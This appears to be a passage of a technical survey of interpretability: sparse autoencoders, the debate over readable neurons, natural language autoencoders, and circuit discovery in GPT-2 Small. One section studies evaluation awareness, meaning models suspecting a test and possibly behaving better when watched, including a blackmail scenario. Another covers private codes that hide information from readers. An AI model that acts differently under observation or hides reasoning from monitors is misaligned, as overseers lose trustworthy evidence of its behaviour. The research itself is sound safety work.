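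These comparisons are fair tests of SAEs as classifiers, but weaker evidence about whether the dictionary's entries are real, because a probe can use all the information in the activation while an SAE classifier can use only what the dictionary kept. They also involve concepts that people had already labelled. Peng and colleagues replied later in 2025 with a paper whose title states its argument, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A probe for harmful intent, for example, can't reveal that a model has also learned a concept nobody thought to label. Nanda had already guessed, in his reply to Bushnaq, that SAEs could be useful tools despite their errors. Researchers still have to confirm what an SAE finds, because a dictionary with millions of labelled entries will also suggest many false hypotheses.

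Both of the best-known teams in this area have since moved away from trying to describe networks in full. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could solve directly. Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team's main aim used to be to break models into interpretable components, but over the past year it has shifted towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. His reasons are mostly about urgency, such as newer models doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, so the change is poor evidence about whether dictionaries are correct.

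### Were the neurons readable all along?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed the evidence for superposition, the idea that made SAEs seem necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that most neurons can be interpreted as they are, and that he and others misread that evidence. He had helped produce it by finding, with Chris Olah, the circuit that introduced superposition to many researchers in 2020. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

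Much of Cammarata's case concerns InceptionV1, in which almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. He retrained it with architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep networks learn, keeping the size and training data the same. He reports that 99–100% of the last-layer neurons in the improved version are easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had neurons for coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several.

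Cammarata also reinterprets the two famous examples. According to the Chinese technology news site Leiphone (雷峰网), he studied the cat-and-car neuron with better visualisation methods, looking at what makes its value strongly negative as well as strongly positive. V shapes, including flames, jets of water from a fireboat and the pointed faces of foxes, made it strongly positive, while round things made it strongly negative. The other example is the 2020 circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks these neurons detect things that face the camera and look the same on both sides, as cars and dogs do in many photographs. He adds that no later neuron reads out the supposedly hidden combination, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second circuit of that kind.

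Another experiment tested what happens when a network has too few neurons. According to Leiphone, a researcher cut one of InceptionV1's early layers from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Each of the ten neurons was readable but broader than before, whereas they should have responded to a mix of unrelated things if networks handle a shortage of neurons by packing such things together. For instance, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had each detected curves at a different angle. Leiphone also reports the researcher's finding that SAE features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, although SAEs are meant to produce narrower features.

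He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one thing comes, during training, to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think the combination was arbitrary.

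The numbers for language models are more tentative. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative end of a neuron's range) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A project he started at OpenAI found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. He says the new figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to ignore it. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

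The essay drew much praise and strong objections. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports three of the objections. Christopher Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and that the essay gives outsiders an unrealistic idea of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata accepted that some people had taken his claims too far, and said that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

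Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. A label describes roughly when a neuron is active, but not how the weights produce that activity or what later layers do with it. A network with a good label on every neuron could still be mostly unexplained.

The 99–100% figure is good evidence that InceptionV1's confusing last layer was largely a product of its design. However, the figure comes from one image model with a modified architecture, and an earlier attempt to make neurons readable through design also gives reason for caution. In 2022 Anthropic changed the nonlinear function in a language model's MLPs, and more of the neurons became interpretable. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* explains that the change may also have made other features harder to find. Anthropic took the result as moderate evidence for superposition.

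The experiment with ten neurons is less decisive than it looks. Superposition works only when few features are active at once, and curves are very common in photographs, so an early layer full of curve detectors is one of the places where the theory would least predict superposition.

Recursive generalization has a different weakness. An imaginative person can find a chain of associations between almost any two things, so examining only the finished neuron is a weak test. Watching neurons during training, as Cammarata did with "iy", is a much better one, because the links have to appear in the right order. It would help to know how often people find an equally convincing chain between the functions of two randomly chosen neurons. Cammarata's neuron labels also need the comparison with untrained networks that cast so much doubt on SAE labels.

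Part of the dispute comes from treating polysemantic neurons and superposition as the same thing. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In the simplest, the features are rotated relative to the neurons. If a layer has two neurons and two features, along (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features. But the two features are perpendicular, so they are not in superposition. Cammarata could therefore be right that polysemantic neurons were poor evidence for superposition, and superposition could still exist elsewhere.

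Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical well-trained transformer working near its capacity, but not among the neurons of its MLPs. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise from interference between features, and that the stream needs compression much more than the MLPs do. In the small transformer, for example, all 12,288 neurons and the attention heads write into the same 768 numbers. If she is right, readable neurons would make SAEs and transcoders less necessary for MLPs, but the stream, which has no equivalent of a neuron to look at, would still need some other method to divide it into parts.

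## Translating activations into text

Dictionary entries need names, which someone has to write and check after training. Other methods skip this step and turn an activation directly into words.

The simplest is the logit lens, which needs no training. A transformer normally chooses its next token by comparing the final residual stream with every row of the vocabulary table. The logit lens makes the same comparison with a vector h from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

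scores = W · norm(h)

Here W is the vocabulary table and norm is the network's final rescaling step. The researcher then lists the highest-scoring tokens, often the top 30. For the small transformer at "canapé", these might include "rouge" and "et". The list shows which words the stream already favours, but single tokens can't express an idea such as "the user is probably French".

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" As *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes it, the oracle is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a placeholder token, and at an early layer the method adds a rescaled copy of the activation to the oracle's residual stream at that token. Training uses questions with known answers, such as what a hidden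 instruction was or which words came just before the activation.

The question can give the oracle a hint, and the oracle may guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of a question shifted their oracles' scores by about 10%. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle given the activations from just before a model answered A or B predicted the answer little better than chance (AUROC 0.55). It also made up answers to arithmetic problems. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still recommends oracles for complex, open-ended questions, such as why a model backtracked in its reasoning.

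### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations without being given a question. An NLA consists of two language models, a verbaliser that turns an activation into English and a reconstructor that turns the English back into an activation.

1. Take an activation h from one layer of the target model, usually about two thirds of the way through, and scale it to length 1.
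2. Give h to the verbaliser, a copy of the target model. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and h takes the place of one token's row from the vocabulary table. The verbaliser writes a description z of four or five short passages.
3. Give z alone to the reconstructor, another copy of the target model that stops at the layer h came from. A learned linear map with a constant term turns its last activation into a guess, AR(z).
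4. Train both models to reduce the average squared error, E‖h − AR(z)‖².

Training has two stages because a plain copy of the model has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word and writes nonsense when given one. In the first, supervised stage, Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text cut off at random points and listed the information a language model would need to predict the next words. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This stage typically gave a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4.

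The second stage is reinforcement learning. The reconstructor keeps learning by ordinary regression, but the verbaliser picks discrete words, so the error can't be backpropagated through them. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of an activation h, and each description z gets a reward of −‖h − AR(z)‖². Suppose h = (0.6, 0.8), and two descriptions lead to the reconstructions (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). Their squared errors are 0.08 and 0.8, so training makes descriptions like the first more likely. This stage raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

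The descriptions also became more informative. A grader using only the text got better at recovering facts about the input, though some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

### Why the text need not be true

Suppose a verbaliser writes "German" wherever it would have written "French", and vice versa. If the reconstructor swaps the two words back before reading, it produces exactly the same activations as before. More generally, let π be any reversible relabelling of texts. Then

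AR(π⁻¹(π(z))) = AR(z)

The loss is unchanged, but a person now reads false descriptions. This is the text version of the earlier problem with autoencoders, where a change to the decoder cancels out a change to the encoder. Denamganaï uses the text version to prove that no reconstruction score can guarantee what a reader will learn from the text.

The loss doesn't require readable English either. In early experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues without the supervised stage, some runs produced garbled text even as FVE rose. The text stays readable because the supervised stage starts the verbaliser off in ordinary English, and a penalty during reinforcement learning discourages its word probabilities from moving far from that starting point. The penalty preserves the style of the text but does not ensure that the text is true.

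An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that the score depends little on whether the descriptions are true. The researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from normal summaries, and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. Claude Opus 4.8 then checked each claim in the trained NLAs' descriptions against the input.

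| Starting summaries | Final FVE | Claims judged plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

One likely reason is that Claude still quoted the last word of the text correctly when told to invent everything else. An NLA trained to describe only the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67, so accurate information about the last token may account for most of the score.

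Reinforcement learning removes some errors. When Claude ended every starting summary with a call to destroy Carthage, the sentence disappeared from the NLA's descriptions within 100 training steps. Because it was the same for every activation, it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false detail that varies with the input can survive because it may still carry useful information.

### Hidden codes

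Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by rewriting descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing, translating into French or shuffling passages lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Shortening the descriptions or removing contradictions lowered FVE more, but those changes also remove information.

These tests work well against codes that depend on exact wording or order. They would miss the swap of "French" and "German", because a good paraphrase keeps the word "German" and the reconstructor still decodes it as French. A better test for such a code uses a second reconstructor that was never trained with the verbaliser.

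*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tests this on small models that process stories and market scenes built from templates, so the true content is known. All five standard training runs produced private codes, meaning that the reconstructor relied on false wording. With an independent reconstructor, the share of coded wording that affected the result fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

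The evidence from larger models is mixed. Denamganaï swapped reconstructors for two released NLAs. For Qwen2.5-7B, an outside reconstructor did at least as well as the original. For Gemma 3 12B, the original reconstructor recovered activations better from some descriptions, which suggests that the descriptions partly use a code private to that NLA. Such codes are therefore a risk of the method, but they don't explain most of the false claims in these NLAs' descriptions.

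### Confabulation

Descriptions often contain confabulations, which are fluent but invented details. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the input was about Korean historical records, and the description named a source that the input never mentioned. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes were true, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

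Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between the descriptions and the SAE features active on the same input. However, SAE features tend to be broad, so this agreement supports the descriptions' themes more than their details.

They also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. However, in the later paper *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as FVE rose. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, the input contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of claims. This standard is stricter than counting only clearly false claims, so the percentages from different studies are not directly comparable.

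The reconstructor gives some evidence about which claims are false, since a claim unrelated to the activation should not help rebuild it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that losing a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than losing a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to judge single claims reliably. Using a released NLA, Dingeto replaced individual claims with false alternatives and detected an effect on the reconstruction for only about 2% of specific claims. That figure is a lower limit, because the test also missed many claims about topics known to be present.

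Denamganaï tested whether a reader could use descriptions from natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to choose a true account of a conversation over similar false ones. On the scoring scale, 0% is uninformed ranking and 100% is perfect ranking. A language model scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it read the NLA descriptions, and 92–100% when it read the conversation itself. Yet the descriptions were good enough to identify which conversation an activation came from, with scores of 58–74% for Qwen. This fits the central argument of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation without describing it correctly.

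In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the problem by adding a short final training stage in which a language model rewards true claims and penalises false ones. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the verbaliser avoided errors by becoming vague.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four, but the remaining two average to (0, 0). Any guess of length 1 therefore has an expected squared error of 2, the same as with no description, so the verbaliser gets no extra reward for a true and useful statement. Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text.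 If the noisy copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the reconstructor can use "horizontal" to pick (1, 0). On three models, this method kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth of confabulation.

### Editing a rhyme

An NLA also lets researchers test a description by changing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written anything, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit".

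They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference gave a steering direction:

Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

h̃ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

They added this vector only at the line break. With α at 0.5 or above, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common ones. The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat".

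This is evidence that the model's state at the line break affects the rhyme and that the reconstructor can translate an edit into an effective change. It is weaker evidence that the original description was accurate. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation, and a vector that only promotes the word "mouse" could produce a similar result. A useful control would be to make the same edit to a description that never mentioned a rabbit. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the plan.

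A second experiment avoids the problem of promoting a particular word. The model was asked for an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, without naming an odd number, and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd answers more often than it did with a random vector. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the vector may act like a new instruction, so the result does not show that the original state was a belief about rewards. The behaviour was also fragile and did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

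### Measuring unspoken suspicion of a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better than it otherwise would. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. A model sometimes mentions that it suspects a test, but it may also suspect one without mentioning it. In one simulated scenario, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer but did not. Its written reasoning did not mention a test, but an NLA description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

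To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses. A language model graded the descriptions, and they counted a transcript as aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions indicated awareness. The language model's grades matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

Nobody can observe what the model really believed, so they made three changes that should affect it:

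- **Tests and real use.** They compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. The measure flagged 2 of 50 coding transcripts from real use, or 4%, which they treated as an approximate noise floor. It exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested.
- **Steering.** They added or subtracted a direction obtained from prompts that told the model it was being tested. On all six evaluations, adding it raised the measure and subtracting it lowered it.
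- **Realism.** They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to resemble real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within noise.

Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives some of the individual rates: 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with less than 1% on ordinary conversations with Claude.

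These results support comparisons, such as "this test arouses more suspicion than that one". They don't show that the model suspected a test 26% of the time, because the rate depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. Suppose each description independently has a 0.5% chance of indicating awareness. Then the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

It would be about 5% with 10 tokens and about 63% with 200. Sampling can also miss real awareness. On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens were rarely near those remarks.

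The 5% threshold is also very close to the noise floor. Two cases out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation at 6% may not differ from real use. The higher rates are more convincing, especially as both flagged coding transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the same three changes. The experiments therefore show that the descriptions track some difference between tests and real use, but not that they track a belief about being tested.

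### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A verbaliser is itself a language model, so its descriptions can include information from its own training. If an activation shows that the input mentions the Eiffel Tower, the verbaliser can add "Paris" whether or not the target model represented Paris.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier methods for this problem. LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model's run and doesn't require training. They first compared these methods with a model that was given only the input text. On six kinds of factual question, such as a country's currency, LIT and the text-only model both averaged 64% with Llama 3.1 8B. A high score on these questions therefore does not show that a method reads anything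 beyond the input.

They then trained a target model on invented facts about the attributes of invented people. The target learned these facts, but both methods scored zero when the verbaliser had not learned the facts too. In the reverse test, only the verbaliser knew the facts. A faithful description of the target's knowledge should have scored about zero, but LIT scored between 12% and 45%. Some of this could be guessing, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. Even so, the two tests together suggest that the answers came largely from the verbaliser's own knowledge.

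Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, which, unlike the methods they tested, are trained on reconstruction. But an NLA's verbaliser starts as a copy of the target model, so the two share almost all their knowledge, which makes it harder to tell where a fact came from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all their tests of informativeness.

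Two studies from 2026 tested NLAs against the input text and reached different results. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions help predict the effect of editing a prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a function in 26 of 30 responses when its parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". An AI agent that had to predict whether such edits would matter did no better with an NLA, an activation oracle or an SAE than with the transcript alone. The NLA's descriptions often mentioned both the relevant feature and the behaviour, but stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

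Bazzani and Mossing found a case where descriptions do help. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blog author's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways they asked, the model did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. The descriptions revealed information that the model did not report when asked directly.

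However, the information was still in the document, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate from the text alone. The verbaliser might also have worked out the answer itself, or training might have made it more likely to state the answer. To control for this, one could train another copy of Qwen3-8B to write similar descriptions from the text, without activations.

Better reconstruction did not always make the descriptions more useful for this purpose. Bazzani and Mossing found that performance on book periods and on methods for solving maths problems rose early in training, then declined while reconstruction kept improving. Information that helps an investigator may contribute little to the squared error.

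Descriptions can also miss information that the activations contain. Denamganaï studied whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, and checked this by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. The absence of something from a description is therefore weak evidence that it is absent from the activations.

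### What can and cannot be checked

The claims in a description need different kinds of evidence.

| Example of a claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The text is about Korean history | Read the text |
| The model expects the next word to be "Dynasty" | See which words it gives high probability |
| A hint caused the model's answer | Remove the hint and run the model again |
| The model believes it is being tested | No direct check, only predictions about related behaviour |

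According to Anthropic's announcement, readers can easily catch invented details about the input by reading it, but similar errors about the model's reasoning are harder to verify. Anthropic therefore reads descriptions for themes and looks for support from other methods before fully trusting a finding.

Accurate claims about the input do not guarantee accurate claims about the model's thoughts. In the extra training by Bazzani and Mossing, for example, the judge rewards and penalises only claims it can check, which excludes claims about the model's inner state. The training can therefore make claims about the input more accurate without improving those about its inner state.

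Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the verbaliser has fewer cues about what an investigator wants to hear, because it receives one activation and no question. They suggest that it might also reveal something that the target model would hide, because its reward depends on rebuilding the activation. But they acknowledge that the verbaliser could infer things that the activation does not contain.

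Researchers can partly make up for the lack of a direct check by training a secret they know into a model. Bazzani and Mossing used versions of Qwen3-8B that keep a particular word secret, and checked whether a judge could guess the word from a description. For six of the words, the standard NLA revealed the secret more reliably from earlier layers than from layer 24, the layer it was trained on. Giving the verbaliser activations from many layers improved the results for those words. However, a secret deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than a suspicion that arose on its own.

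## Tracing a behaviour to a circuit

Even an accurate description of an activation does not show which components produced it or which ones use it. To find out, researchers look for a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and their connections that produces a particular behaviour. Identifying a circuit is a claim about how the network works internally, so researchers test this claim by changing parts of the network and measuring what happens.

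### How to find a circuit

The best-known circuit is the one behind the Mary and John sentences that Makelov and colleagues later used to study dormant pathways. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, asked how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their work follows a procedure that is now standard:

1. Choose a task and a metric. Here the metric is the logit difference, which is the network's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.
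2. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the information the task needs. Wang and colleagues paired each sentence with one that had the same structure but three unrelated names, so no name was the obvious answer.
3. Run both prompts, and replace one component's activation in one run with its activation from the other.
4. Keep the components whose replacement changes the metric.
5. Neutralise everything else and check whether the behaviour survives.

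Step 3 is activation patching, which works in two directions (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*). Noising puts an activation from the altered prompt into the original run to test whether the component is necessary. Denoising puts an activation from the original prompt into the altered run to test whether the component is sufficient. The two tests can give different results. Suppose two heads, A and B, each carry the relevant signal on the original prompt but not on the altered one.

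| Change | If the behaviour needs both A and B | If either A or B is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Noising A | The behaviour disappears | No change |
| Denoising A | No change | The behaviour returns |

A researcher who uses only noising will miss head A when either head is enough to produce the behaviour, and one who uses only denoising will miss it when the behaviour needs both.

Step 5 requires a neutral value for each component outside the circuit. Zeros gave noisy results, so Wang and colleagues used each component's average over the sentences with three unrelated names. Averages over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name appears twice, which is much of what the task requires.

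Patching every connection separately is slow. By one way of counting, GPT-2 Small has 32,491 of them. Automated methods either remove the connections with the smallest measured effects one after another or estimate all the effects at once from gradients:

effect ≈ (h_altered − h_original)·∇m(h_original)

where m is the metric as a function of the activation h. This is accurate only if m is close to linear between the two activations.

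### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. At each step they used path patching, which changes a head's activation only along chosen paths. This separates the head's direct effect from its effects through other heads.

Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) directly raise the score of the right name. At the final "to", these heads attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output, so Wang and colleagues named them Name Mover Heads. To check the copying, they multiplied the residual stream at various names by each head's weights. The same name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

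The next step was to explain why these heads attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Four heads in layers 7 and 8 write into the Name Movers' queries and reduce their attention to "John". These four depend on earlier heads that are active at the second "John" and detect that the name has already appeared. The earlier heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John", not the name itself. Patching in their output from sentences with a different position signal lowered the metric at least 88% as much as patching the four later heads did. Patching in their output from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

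The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. One class lowers the score of the right name, and Wang and colleagues speculate that it protects the model from being confidently wrong. The explanation covers only attention. All the MLPs keep running normally in these experiments, and when Wang and colleagues neutralised every MLP after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

### Sufficiency, necessity and completeness

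Let F(S) be the average logit difference when the components in S run normally and the rest are fixed at their average values. Let M be the whole network and C the proposed circuit.

- C is **sufficient** if F(C) is close to F(M).
- C is **necessary** if F(M without C) is much lower than F(M).
- C is **complete** if F(C without K) is close to F(M without K) for every set K of components in C. In other words, the circuit and the network must respond alike to damage.

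Wang and colleagues call the first property faithfulness. Their circuit had a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full network's 3.56. But when they removed all three Name Mover Heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named Backup Name Movers, then performed the same function.

A backup head can hide the effect of removing another head. Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit difference, and a later head B adds 3 minus whatever A added. Setting A's output to zero leaves their combined contribution at 3, because B then adds 3 instead of 0.

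| Run | A adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Without A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Without B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Without either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the normal run, head A contributes the entire total of 3 and head B contributes 0, yet removing either head alone changes nothing. Path patching reveals A's role by removing its contribution while holding B at 0, which lowers the total from 3 to 0. Wang and colleagues could find the Name Movers this way even though the network works almost as well without them. Méloux and colleagues call a behaviour overdetermined when several pathways are each enough to produce it.

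The completeness test detects backups missing from the circuit. If C contains only A, removing A leaves a circuit that scores 0 and a network that scores 3. There are far too many possible sets K to try them all, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets chosen by a search for the largest mismatch. The circuit passed on the first two kinds of set, but the search found sets for which the circuit and the network differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

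Testing only for sufficiency would have led to a worse circuit. A simpler version, without the backup heads and the heads that lower the right answer's score, differed from the full network by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. But the simpler version's incompleteness was much easier to show.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. With an extra sentence about Mary, the model wrongly rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

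### How many circuits fit one behaviour?

A circuit that passes all these tests may not be the only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), an earlier paper led by Méloux, examined networks small enough to check every possible explanation. One network had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations, meaning ways of assigning logical roles to its parts.

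The opposite approach starts with an algorithm and looks for a place in the network that matches it. In the same paper, this produced 159 perfect matches. Part of a network trained to recognise handwritten digits contained 3,209 circuits.

Some of this variety may be harmless. Relabelling a hidden unit's high value "false" instead of "true" turns OR into NOR and changes the next unit's role to compensate, but the computation is the same. Other differences matter, because circuits made of different parts predict different results when someone removes one of those parts.

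These counts are hard to extrapolate to language models. The number of circuits rose with the size of the network but fell when the network had to learn more tasks, and language models are both larger and trained on far more tasks. The results do show that passing the usual tests does not establish that a circuit is the only one for a behaviour.

Makou and colleagues looked for multiple circuits in real language models and reached a more reassuring conclusion. In their copying task, the model reads a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and should continue with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data and ran each search three times, which gave 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

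Circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but connections found with one group also helped with the others. In all models except the smallest, a core shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits for the same computation. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two separate rules. The tests found the difference in the six models where direct ablation had confirmed that the rules used different components.

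Makou and colleagues also found a flaw in a common way of scoring circuits. If a circuit includes a connection from head A to head B, many studies keep all of A's other connections too. Keeping them raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's connections. They suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

### Would two analysts agree?

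*Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026) asked the more practical question of whether two competent analysts who used circuits to document how the same system works would submit compatible statements. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work.

The study used GPT-2 Small and the Mary and John task, and varied seven choices:

- the method of scoring connections
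- the way of neutralising components
- the altered prompts
- the metric
- the threshold that determines the circuit's size
- the wording of the task
- the random seed, which selects the prompts

Fixed code then turned each circuit into a statement about where the behaviour mainly occurs (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves. Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a statement.

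The flip rate is the chance that two randomly chosen combinations give different statements. If a share p₁ of them give the first statement, p₂ the second and so on, then

flip rate ≈ 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

The result was 73.2%. The most common statement, at 41.1% of the total, placed the behaviour in early layers and many components. The second most common, at 28.5%, placed it in late layers and few components. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) had also found many different circuits for this task in GPT-2 Small when it varied several settings together, and no method was consistently more stable than the others.

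Each option is defensible in the sense that it came from published software, but that doesn't make every combination defensible. More than half the combinations produced no circuit that met the threshold. The share lost ranged from 0.3% for one metric to 77.9% for another, so one of the four metrics accounts for 52% of the surviving statements.

Circuit size is a bigger problem. All 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 connections led to the same statement. By the study's counts, these make up most of the 3,107 statements that place the behaviour in early layers and many components. Randomly chosen circuits that large also always produce a single statement, so this one may reflect circuit size more than anything about GPT-2. The smallest circuits had 10 connections and got about 51% of examples right, roughly the same as guessing between two names. A careful analyst would not submit such a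 circuit as an explanation. Much of the contradiction between early and late layers therefore comes from comparing circuits that are too large to be informative with circuits that barely work.

When the study compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to about 27%, compared with 42% for random circuits. The 27% average includes the very large circuits, for which the rate was zero. At each size from 10 to 2,000 connections, the rate was between 34% and 58%. The 73% figure overstates how often competent analysts would contradict each other, but the remaining disagreement is still too large for an official document.

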